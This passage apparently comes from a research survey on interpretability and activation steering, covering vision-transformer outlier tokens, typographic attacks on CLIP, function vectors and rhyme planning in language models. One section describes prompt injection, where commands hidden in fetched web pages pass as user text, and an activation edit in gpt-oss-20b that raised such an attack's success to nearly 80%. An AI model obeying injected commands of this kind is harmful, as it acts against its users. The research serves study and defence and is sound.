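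The CLIP model that Lu and colleagues studied normally formed two or three outlier patches per image. When they masked the most prominent one in the middle layers, another patch became an outlier in its place, and this continued as they masked more. Masking only one of these storage patches early on can therefore make it look less important than it is, much like self-repair in language models.

Removing outliers in the final layers doesn't cause new ones to form. When Lu and colleagues replaced the outliers there with nearby ordinary patches, CLIP ranked the correct picture for a caption first 37.5% of the time, up from 35.3%. By then, the outliers seem to have served their purpose and mainly draw the class token's attention away from more useful patches.

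### Global information leaking out of the class token

*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* traces part of the outliers' content to the class token. In the large version of DINOv2, background patches that later became outliers gave up to 40% of their attention to the class token by layer 15. Their norms rose sharply around layer 17, and the class token began to attend strongly to them around layers 18 to 20.

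To test whether the early attention caused the later changes, the researchers capped how much any patch could attend to the class token. They redistributed the excess attention among the other tokens and did not modify the class token's own attention weights.

| Maximum attention to the class token | Average norm of outliers | Average norm of other background patches |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 523 | 54 |
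| 0.3 | 354 | 53 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 |
| 0 | 124 | 49 |

The steady decline is good evidence that reading the class token helps create outliers. It isn't the only cause, because the outliers' norm stayed more than twice that of other background patches even with this reading blocked. Blocking it reduced the norm by 89% in DINOv2's giant model but by only 18% in OpenCLIP.

Blocking this route also improved local detail, raising OpenCLIP's score for marking out objects in one set of photographs from 33.4 to 40.5. These results establish a causal route for global information, but we can't tell from a smaller norm whether the encoder now perceives a different object.

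### Keeping written words out of the class token

Misleading text is a more direct test of perception. If someone writes "Goose" across a photograph of a cat, CLIP may label it a goose. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found that information about the object builds up gradually in the class token, while information about the written word appears abruptly in the second half of the network.

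They looked for the attention heads responsible by measuring how much of the class token's attention to patches fell on text. Starting with the highest-scoring heads, they switched off each one whose removal made the model more resistant to misleading text, and stopped before ordinary accuracy fell by a full percentage point. They switched off at most about 10% of the heads. The edit removes only what these heads add to the class token and leaves their effects on the patches unchanged.

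The same heads can also work as a dial. Hufe and colleagues set the class token's attention to itself to $\alpha$ and rescaled its attention to each patch $j$:

$$a'_{\text{class}} = \alpha, \qquad a'_j = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_j}{\sum_k a_k}.$$

Raising $\alpha$ made the written word less likely to determine the label, and lowering it made the word more influential. This control works only when the word is already in the picture.

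Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found text-reading heads without labelled pictures. They broke each head's output into simpler features and looked at which pictures activated each one. The pictures that activate a feature for writing may have nothing in common except the writing, unlike those that activate a feature for dogs, which resemble one another. They set $\alpha$ to 1 in the heads dominated by writing features, so that the class token received no information from the patches through those heads.

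They also tried an adaptive version, which intervenes only when a head adds an unusually large amount to the class token. The table shows how accurately OpenCLIP names the object, averaged over five model sizes. The last three columns give results on sets of pictures with misleading text.

| Defence | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
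| Hufe and colleagues | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, always on | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, adaptive | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

These gains are hard to explain as an answer bias, because the edit doesn't specify an answer yet restores the right label for many different objects. It removes a competing source of information, so the object in the photograph determines the result.

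The edits reduce ordinary accuracy only slightly on average, but some losses are larger. Liu and colleagues' always-on edit lowered the largest model's accuracy by 2.9 points, and the adaptive version reduced that loss to 0.4. Hufe and colleagues' defence lowered one model's accuracy on types of aircraft by 1.7 points. A model that no longer responds to writing may also miss useful text, such as the name on a medicine bottle. Hufe and colleagues recommend their edited models where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading text.

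Jiang and colleagues found another defence by moving outliers onto the text in an image. They located the text with text-recognition software and activated the outlier-producing neurons at those patches, which made the patches lose their local content. This cut the success rate of attacks on CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the text in the original picture worked about as well, cutting the rate to 7.6%.

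Protecting the class token may not protect a vision-language model built on the same encoder. Models such as LLaVA also use the patch vectors, which can still encode the written word. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Writing in a different picture

There is little research on putting chosen content into registers. The experiments above move information, mask it or block its route, but none replaces one image's registers with another's to test whether the encoder then recognises the second image's object.

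DINOv2's giant model would be a good one to test, since its last layer relies heavily on registers. A researcher could copy all the registers from a run on a photograph of a dog into a run on a photograph of a cat, at different layers, and check which animal a classifier predicts from the final class token. Swapping the class token as well would show whether it had been preserving information about the cat. As with the [EOI] swap, using photographs that also differ in setting or number of animals would help show whether the swap changed more than the label.

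## What does an edit at the last token of a prompt change?

An edit at the last token of a prompt can make a language model do a task it would otherwise fail, such as translating a word. But in the two cases that Shih and colleagues studied most closely, inserting the vector the model would naturally have had there did almost nothing. The edits that worked were 26 and 77 times larger than the natural difference.

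The last token is an obvious place to try an edit, because it is the only token that can attend to the whole prompt, and the model predicts the first token of its answer from it. In a chat model, the last token is usually part of the formatting that opens the reply, so it has little meaning of its own, like a full stop.

### What the last token holds before an answer

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared sources of steering vectors. They tried to get three chat models to mention a subject such as coffee, write in a style such as heavy emoji use, refuse requests, or talk readable nonsense. They took vectors from different texts but always added them in the same way, while the model was generating its answer. The score is the share of answers that showed the behaviour and stayed readable.

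| Text that supplied the vector | Last token | Average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and an answer showing it | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best vectors came from the end of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before the model had written anything, and the weakest came from answers that already showed it. Ye and colleagues conclude that the last prompt token is useful because it represents what the model is about to do.

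They checked this with 16 tasks, such as giving antonyms, that are finished once the answer appears. Vectors read just before an answer such as "small" steered the model far better than an average over text that already included the answer.

The last token's vector also holds a lot that is unrelated to the behaviour. When the researchers removed the instruction and examples but kept the final question and the start of the reply, the vector stayed quite similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.82 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B. Subtracting this shared part before averaging raised Gemma's success rate from 29% to 86%.

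These scores use the best layer and strength for each method, so settings chosen in advance would probably do worse. Because the researchers added their vectors only to generated tokens, the results show what the last prompt token contains but not the effect of editing it.

### Function vectors and task vectors

Two groups reported in 2023 that a vector at the last token could encode a task. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson gave a model several examples of a task and saved the last token's vector at a middle layer. When they replaced the last token's vector with the saved one in a prompt that had a new question but no examples, the model could often do the task.

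In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues traced much of this information to a small number of attention heads. They built a vector from those heads' outputs, and adding it could make the model perform the task even in ordinary prose unlike the original examples.

Shih and colleagues used the same method. For English-to-Spanish translation, a correct prompt has ten examples, such as "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", followed by a new English word. A shuffled prompt has the same words and the same last token, but it doesn't demonstrate the task because it pairs the words wrongly, such as "dog" with "gato".

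To find the heads that matter, the researchers run the model on shuffled prompts and replace one head's output at the last token with $\bar{a}_h$, its average output on correct prompts. They score the head by how much this raises the probability of the right answer:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[p\big(y_i \mid \text{shuffled}_i,\ a_h \leftarrow \bar{a}_h\big) - p\big(y_i \mid \text{shuffled}_i\big)\Big].$$

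The function vector is the sum of the best heads' average outputs, $v = \sum_h \bar{a}_h$. Shih and colleagues used three heads in Qwen2.5 7B and one in Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged each head's output over 45 correct prompts. They added $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at the last token.

### Does the function vector restore the natural state?

If a function vector works by putting the model in the state that correct examples would have produced, then the last token's vector from a prompt with correct examples should also work when inserted at the same layer. In that case, the function vector should also still work after the researcher shrinks it to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts.

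Shih and colleagues tested both predictions in two settings. Qwen changed verbs from the present to the past tense, with the edit at layer 7 and $\alpha = 15$. Llama translated English words into Spanish, with the edit at layer 8 and $\alpha = 10$. They picked these settings on other prompts because steering worked well there, then ran the comparison on 64 new prompts per model. Every run began with a shuffled prompt, and the researchers changed only the last token's vector, in one of five ways:

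1. Replace it with the vector from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and again at every later layer.
2. Make the same replacement at the chosen layer only.
3. Add the function vector once, at full strength.
4. Add the function vector after shrinking it to the size of that prompt's natural difference.
5. Add some other direction, scaled up to the size of the function vector.

They measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer from the same list. If $\Delta_i(c)$ is the amount by which edit $c$ raises this margin on prompt $i$, and $G_i$ is the gain from the first edit, then the normalised score compares the totals over all 64 prompts:

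$$E(c) = \frac{\Delta_1(c) + \dots + \Delta_{64}(c)}{G_1 + \dots + G_{64}}.$$

A value of 0 means no average improvement, and 1 means the same average improvement as repeated replacement. With repeated replacement, both models gave the right answer a higher probability than the other answer on all 64 prompts. The average margin rose by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, equivalent to multiplying the ratio of the right answer's probability to the other's by about 82 and 14, respectively.

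| Edit at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt vector at all remaining layers | 1 | 1 |
| Correct-prompt vector at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| *Other directions, same size as the function vector:* | | |
| Natural difference for the same prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
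| Average natural difference from other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for a different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Both predictions failed. In Qwen, the function vector had a length of 210.80, compared with a median natural difference of 2.74. In Llama, the figures were 20.22 and 0.78. These large vectors don't recreate the state the model would have reached at that layer with correct examples.

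The failure of the one-layer replacement is less surprising given the layer chosen. The heads that supply the function vector are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, well after the edits at layers 7 and 8, so the natural vector at the edited layer can't contain what those heads write later. After the replacement, the heads still read the shuffled examples and write the wrong output, unless the researcher keeps overwriting the result, as in the first edit.

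A natural vector taken from a later layer might therefore work much better. That would also fit the 2023 task-vector results, which came from middle layers and from prompts without misleading examples.

The size of the function vector is harder to dismiss. With $\alpha$ at 15 and 10, the edits were many times larger than even the average combined output of the heads they came from.

Shih and colleagues also tested whether the model quickly converts the added vector into something that lasts. They added a function vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place any changes the layers in between had made. They did this for seven vectors in each model, drawn from four word tasks.

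In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector eliminated the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. Much of the effect survived only when the subtraction came at layers 22–24 or later of 28 in Qwen, and at layers 18–25 or later of 32 in Llama. At those depths, unrelated directions also affected the answers. Late layers may use the added vector directly, much as they normally use the output of the heads, but the experiment didn't identify which components use it.

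### Is the effect specific to the task?

In Llama, only the function vector for the right task clearly helped. In Qwen, the vector for a different task did at least as well as the right one, so the improvement is weak evidence that the edit specified the past-tense task. A random direction had a much smaller effect on Qwen, but several meaningful directions were interchangeable.

This does not establish a general difference between Qwen and Llama, because Shih and colleagues point out that the task, layer and strength also differed between the two settings.

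They then tested whether the edit pushes the model towards the right answer, whatever form that answer takes. They kept the task the same but had the model respond with one of two arbitrary labels, and switched which label stood for the correct answer. Let $g_0$ be the edit's effect on the preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and $g_1$ the same effect when label 1 is correct. Then

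$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}.$$

An edit that favours the correct answer would give a positive $S$, because the preference should rise in the first case and fall in the second. $T$ measures a fixed bias towards one label.

| Model | $S$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.315 | −1.094 |
| Llama | −0.250 | 0.225 |

$S$ was negative in both models. On average, the edit raised Llama's preference for label 0 by about 0.48 when label 0 was wrong and hardly changed it when label 0 was right. Without the edit, Qwen followed the switched labels on 93.3% of the pairs and Llama on 70.3%, so both models could use the labels to some extent.

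This counts against the idea that a function vector carries a general "correct answer" signal, and part of its effect looks like an answer bias. But picking a label is a different task from writing a Spanish word, so a vector built for writing Spanish words might interfere with picking labels.

Shih and colleagues edited only the last token, so all the earlier tokens still came from the shuffled prompt. They caution that the task might be represented at other positions, spread over several of them, or assembled in later layers. In a separate model that they had trained to write out its current state, editing one token did change the information that later steps used, so single-token edits don't always fail.

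### How strong an edit each position can take

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added vectors for 100 concepts, including C++ syntax and HTML attributes, to the residual streams of two small chat models. They added the vectors at tokens in the prompt, the answer or both, and for each choice looked for the smallest multiplier that made most outputs incoherent.

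| Tokens edited | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and generated tokens | 3 | 3 |

Gemma tolerated an edit 10 times stronger at the last prompt token than across the whole prompt, and Llama tolerated one 16 times stronger. A strength that is safe at one position can therefore ruin the output when applied to the whole prompt. These figures are limits on what the models tolerate, and they don't measure how strong an edit must be to work.

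The damage doesn't seem to depend only on the total amount added. In the third row, editing every token of the answer, which could run to 32 tokens, was no more harmful than editing the last prompt token alone. Editing the whole prompt may be worse because it leaves the model with no undisturbed text to read when it starts to answer.

Gao and colleagues also examined why a steering vector works even when it differs from the change an instruction would produce. For each prompt, they measured how the last token's vector changed when they added an instruction to mention the concept. They then split the steering vector into a part parallel to this change and a part perpendicular to it, and gradually removed the perpendicular part.

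With less of the component that doesn't match the natural change, the concept needed a stronger edit to appear, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. The same trade-off appeared when only the last prompt token was steered. This component therefore seems partly responsible both for making the concept appear and for making the text less coherent. This helps explain how Llama's function vector could succeed when an equally large step along the natural difference had no benefit.

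The natural change also doesn't indicate how strong an edit a particular prompt will need. In Gemma, prompts with similar natural changes were no more likely than others to need similar strengths (correlation −0.034).

Very strong edits can also fail to control behaviour. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), researchers tried to change how Gemma 3 4B gambles by adding a direction that separates realised gains and losses from unrealised ones. They added it at the final token during generation, at strengths of up to 150, and had only weak control over the wagers.

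### Choosing which tokens to edit

Most steering methods repeat the edit at every generated token. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) instead edits tokens chosen at random. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxic language from editing every token. Making the text more fearful or sad took more edits, with 70% of tokens giving over 75% of the full effect.

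The researchers used the same strength throughout those comparisons. When they tuned it separately for each share of tokens edited, the best strength tended to rise as the share fell. A single-token edit is the extreme case, so it is not surprising that it needs a large vector.

They also tried editing an unbroken block of 32 or 64 tokens at the start. For fear in Llama, editing a random half of the tokens had about twice the effect of editing the 32-token block. But the block method makes one random choice per text about whether to edit it, so at the same setting it leaves half of the texts unedited. In the texts it did edit, the average effect may have been about as large as with scattered tokens.

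Later in 2026, the same group replaced the coin flip with a choice based on the model's internal vectors (*Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues). One method edits the tokens whose vectors point least towards the desired behaviour. Another also tracks recent tokens, so it intervenes more often when the text has been drifting from the target for some time.

With only a small share of tokens edited, these methods had two to three times the effect of choosing tokens at random or choosing those where the model was uncertain about the next word. With about half of the tokens edited, the second method achieved 89–92% of the full effect on fear and sadness.

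Editing fewer tokens also did less damage. In a test of toxicity reduction on Gemma 2 2B, editing every token raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, from 23.0 to 41.2. The second method edited half of the tokens and raised it to 23.9.

Neither study limited the edit to a single token. Both tried to change qualities that run through a whole text, and they kept applying the edit as the model wrote its answer. An edit at the last prompt token comes before the first word of the answer, so it suits a one-word translation better than a change of tone over several paragraphs.

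### The perceived user and role

Models infer a user's traits, such as gender or level of education, and adjust their answers accordingly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that these inferences have no fixed token position, which makes them hard to access. The researchers therefore had the model fill in a Wikipedia-style information box about the user, so that an inference such as "male" became the next word.

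The last token of a conversation gives a partial view of how the model sees the user. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) read 13 user attributes from it in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured accuracy against the model's own answers to questions about the user, which might be wrong about the real person. Simple classifiers trained on ordinary conversations scored between 0.70 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

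Classifiers trained on prompts with explicit cues about the user did much worse on ordinary conversations. In Llama 3.1 8B, they scored 0.99 on other prompts with explicit cues but 0.43 on ordinary conversations. An edit built from explicit statements could therefore use a direction that has little to do with what the model infers about the user from ordinary conversation. These classifiers only read the last token, so their scores don't show whether changing that token alone would change how the model perceives the user.

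A speaker's role seems even less suited to a single-token edit. Chat models have to distinguish the user's instructions from text that a tool has fetched, such as a web page. An attacker can exploit mistakes by hiding a command in the page, which is known as prompt injection. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measures the perceived role at each token. The researchers put the same text inside different role markers and trained classifiers to recognise the role from a token's vector. Because each token is measured separately, a hidden command can look like the user's words while the text around it doesn't.

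Changing that perceived role can change what a model does. At layer 11 of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, one edit shifted a hidden command along a vector for the difference between user text and tool text. This raised the attack's success rate from almost 0 to nearly 80%. An edit in the opposite direction, on a command that looked like the user's, cut the success rate to nearly 0. Both edits covered the command's tokens, so they don't show that editing one token would have been enough.

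## Does a newline hold the plan for a rhyme, and in which models?

In a few language models, changing the vector at one newline changes the word that ends the next line of a poem. Researchers have found this in two of Anthropic's Claude models, in Gemma 2 9B and in Gemma 3 27B. Similar edits had little or no effect on the rhyme in Llama and Qwen models or in the other Gemma models they tested, even where the newline's vector contained information about the rhyme.

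These experiments are about what a model is going to write, whereas a perception edit changes what it has read. They are still relevant to delimiters as summary positions, because the newline would be storing the rhyme for use at later tokens. The distinction is also less clear here, because swapping the sound "-ight" for "-ear" at the newline may make the model continue as if the first line had ended differently, which is close to a perception edit. By contrast, swapping "rabbit" for "habit" keeps the sound and changes only the target rhyme word.

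*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines "plan", as used here, by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning). That representation must also shape the words in between so that the later word fits (backward planning).

### The result in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to choose "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line.

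They examined the model with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using 30 million units, few of which are active at once. They call these units features, and many respond to one recognisable concept. They traced back from the output "rabbit" and found important features at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the closing sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

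To test this, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features at one token at a time and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the final word only when they did it at the newline. Suppressing "rabbit" there also changed the middle of the line. The model wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit", dropping the "like" that led up to "rabbit".

The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" with one injection and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" with the other. Neither line rhymes with "light", so the edit replaced the planned word but lost the rhyme. Both lines still build up to their last word, whereas an edit that only made "green" more likely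 might have produced it immediately. One published example of a "rabbit" injection ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the edit can convey the concept of the animal as well as the word.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

### Another method, and a later Claude model

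In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied the same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an internal vector in words, and another to turn the description back into a vector. The description of the vector at the newline after "grab it" mentioned a rabbit.

They rewrote it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions to vectors and added the difference, $\Delta$, at the newline only:

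$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the original. At that strength and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were muddled, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat".

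The researchers also replaced the newline's whole vector with the one built from the rewritten description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, it consistently produced "mouse", as long as they replaced the vector at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan.

The Haiku result therefore doesn't depend on the transcoder, although both studies come from Anthropic and share one couplet. The Opus 4.6 result is harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that they may have edited the wrong layer, that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or that their method may have reconstructed the vector imperfectly.

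### From the last word to the newline in Gemma 3 27B

*Where's the Plan?* used ordinary activation patching, which needs no second network, on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Each test used two first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". The researchers patched vectors from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, either at the last word or at the newline. They counted a patch as successful if the model's second line rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". They used five pairs of lines and sampled 20 continuations for each.

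In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the newline began to work at about the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of the lines took the new rhyme. The researchers call this a handoff because control of the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline. The peak is uncertain because there were so few pairs, and their individual rates at that layer ranged from 40% to 90%.

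None of the other 13 models showed a handoff. The next table gives the share of lines that switched to the new rhyme when the researchers patched a position at every layer at once.

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
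| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

The high figures for the last word show that, in most of these models, later tokens get the rhyme from that word rather than from the newline. They aren't evidence of a plan, because replacing the word's vector at every layer is almost the same as typing "fear" instead of "fright".

Yet in the largest model of each family, simple classifiers could predict the coming rhyme word from the newline's vector, and much better than from the first token of the second line. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B apparently store something about the rhyme at the newline but make little use of it. Similarly, the question tokens in Qwen3-VL held an object's name but didn't control the answer.

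In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers found five attention heads, in layers 28 and 30, that carry rhyme information from the last word to the newline. Three of them give the last word at least 95% of their attention when they update the newline. To isolate this route, the researchers changed only the last word's vector, saved the five heads' resulting outputs at the newline, and inserted them into an otherwise normal run. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of lines, nearly as often as when they replaced the newline's whole vector at the best layer. Patching any one of the five heads alone had no measurable effect, nor did patching random sets of heads.

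### Steering 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan*, compared 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, many in both original and instruction-tuned versions. For each pair of rhymes, they computed a steering vector from the average vectors of 85 first lines per rhyme and added it at a single token with a strength of 1.5.

Steering at the last word worked in all the models, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where the effect was slightly weaker than at the last word. In one example, the first line ended in "reddish brick", and Gemma 2 9B continued, "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain" at the newline, it instead favoured "sun and rain" after "enduring".

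The edit therefore affected words before the rhyme. To measure this more generally, the researchers took second lines the models had written, removed the last word, and had the models fill in the ending without seeing the first line. If the remaining words lead naturally to "rain", the model should often supply a word that rhymes with it. All 23 models did this more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one.

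Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B account for much of the effect. In four examples, setting only these heads' outputs to their values under steering recovered 59–93% of the change in the logit difference. Both heads attend to the newline and the last word, so an edit at the newline still leaves them an unedited copy of the rhyme at the last word. This may be why steering is weaker at the newline than at the last word.

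Maar and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's vectors into simpler features, much as a transcoder does for MLP outputs. One feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to words that rhyme with "night". It is also active at the newline after a couplet's first line, when the model still has to produce a rhyme, but not at the newline after the second. With a vector built from this feature and one for "-eep", applied at the newline, they changed the rhyme in 832 of 1,000 lines. The matching feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the newline.

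Steering the models toward a particular word was harder than steering them toward a rhyme. Steering between "night" and "light", which rhyme, changed the chance of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The newline in these models may encode something closer to a sound than to the specific word found in Haiku.

### An edit that changes the next word but not the rhyme

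*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis* (Éric Jacopin, 2026) steered rhymes in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and presented the result as a replication of the Haiku experiment. Jacopin's later paper, *Planning or Improvisation* (2026), corrects that reading. The edits worked only at the last token before the rhyme word, not at the newline.

The later study covers seven settings, each combining a transcoder, a rhyme and a small model of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word. Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and added one for a different word, trying this edit at each token of the prompt and at eight strengths.

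The edit had its effect at the final token in six settings and one token earlier in the seventh. Only two effects were large enough to change what the model would write. They raised the probability of the injected word to 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 85% in Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 pairings of a prompt with an injected feature and found a detectable effect in 247, always at the final token.

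This test favours the final token, because an edit there can act directly on the next word. Random directions also had most of their influence there, though their influence was far smaller. Jacopin therefore ran a second test in which the prompt stopped at the newline and the model wrote the whole fourth line. This produced 8,640 lines, a quarter of them without any edit. The table compares that quarter with lines written after the full edit at the newline.

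| Model and injected word | Lines in each condition | Edited lines that began with the word | Lines ending in the injected rhyme, unedited | Lines ending in the injected rhyme, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, "around" | 720 | 703 | 21 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B with a larger transcoder, "can" | 720 | 366 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, "that" | 540 | 470 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, "myself" | 180 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

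In three settings, the edit mostly determined the next word, and then its effect faded. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which opens with the injected word but keeps the poem's original rhyme. The rise from 21 to 38 in the first row is misleading because it includes lines that begin with "around" and then repeat it at the end. When lines with "around" before the last word are excluded, the counts fall from 21 to 20 without the edit and from 38 to 4 with it. Jacopin chose this counting method after seeing the data, but the original method leads to the same conclusion.

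The features could still influence the end of the line when edited at a token closer to it. Jacopin applied the "around" edit at different tokens of a line that Gemma had already written. At the most effective token, the edit gave "around" a median probability of 88% as the final word, compared with less than 0.01% at the newline.

Better features might have worked where these failed, so Jacopin also patched the newline directly in Gemma 2 2B. The two poems in each pair differed only in the last word of the third line. Replacing the newline's vector at every layer with the one from the other poem produced that poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit, a difference small enough to be chance. The test could have detected a success rate of about 1.4%. The two poems' vectors differed, so the newline's vector contained some information about the last word, but that difference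 hardly affected the rhyme.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, had reached a similar conclusion about the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Given the carrot couplet, that model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that pointed to a later word and whose suppression both removed that word and changed the words leading up to it, but found none in the poem. Features for "habit" mattered only at the step that produced that word.

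The same procedure did find plans when the model wrote computer code. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for that "1" was already active several tokens before the model wrote it. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket early and leave out the sorting rule. Because the method can detect a plan in this model, its failure to find one in the poem is more informative.

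### How planning changes with size

Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest usually chose correctly. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and disabling them made "an" less likely.

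For couplets, the researchers turned down the rhyme features at the end of the first line and turned up those from a different couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for its ordinary rhymes. This was forward planning, but they found little sign of backward planning. The words the model wrote under steering made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did.

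This seems to disagree with Maar and colleagues, who found that lines led up to their rhymes in every model, including Qwen3. But Maar and colleagues removed the first line before asking for an ending, so only the words of the second line could suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, so the model could look up the rhyme again, which may have hidden a modest contribution from the words in between.

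Hanna and Ameisen also observed that the larger Qwen3 models look up the rhyme late. As the second line nears its end, features that mark this point direct attention back to the end of the first line, and the model copies the rhyme's sound forward from there. Their edit covered the end of the first line, and the patching results for Qwen3 suggest that most of its effect came from the last word rather than the newline.

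### Size, the tool, or a difference between models

Size matters within a family. Newline patching had no effect in Gemma 3 12B but a large effect in Gemma 3 27B, and Jacopin's null results come only from very small models. But size can't explain the pattern across families, because the newline controls the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B and not in Llama 3.1 70B. A large model can write a good couplet without routing the rhyme through the newline.

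How the studies chose their features could explain some of the failures. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a line the model had written. Jacopin searched for features that directly promote rhyming words, and such features are the most likely to act on the next token. In one Qwen3 setting, injecting a different feature multiplied the target word's probability by 33,860 instead of 3.5, though the probability still reached only 0.9%. A study that tried only one feature could easily have missed an effect or exaggerated it.

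However, the models still differ when researchers use methods that don't rely on features. Activation patching and averaged steering vectors both work at the newline in Gemma 3 27B, and both fail there in Llama and Qwen. Jacopin's patching test found no effect there in Gemma 2 2B either. A real difference in how models route information therefore best explains most of the pattern. The models tested on logic puzzles similarly differed in their use of full stops.

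The cause of the difference is unknown. Instruction tuning isn't necessary for steering at the newline to work, because Maar and colleagues could do it in the base versions of both Gemma models. Tokenisation is another possible cause, since Qwen and Llama merge a comma and the newline after it into one token, while Gemma keeps them separate. But the first lines that Maar and colleagues print don't end in a comma, and the model families still differed in that study.

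The last word of the first line, in an early layer, is a better place to start when trying to change a rhyme in an unfamiliar model. Patching there was broadly effective in all three model families that *Where's the Plan?* tested, from about 3 billion parameters upwards.

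## Can training turn a token into an editable state?

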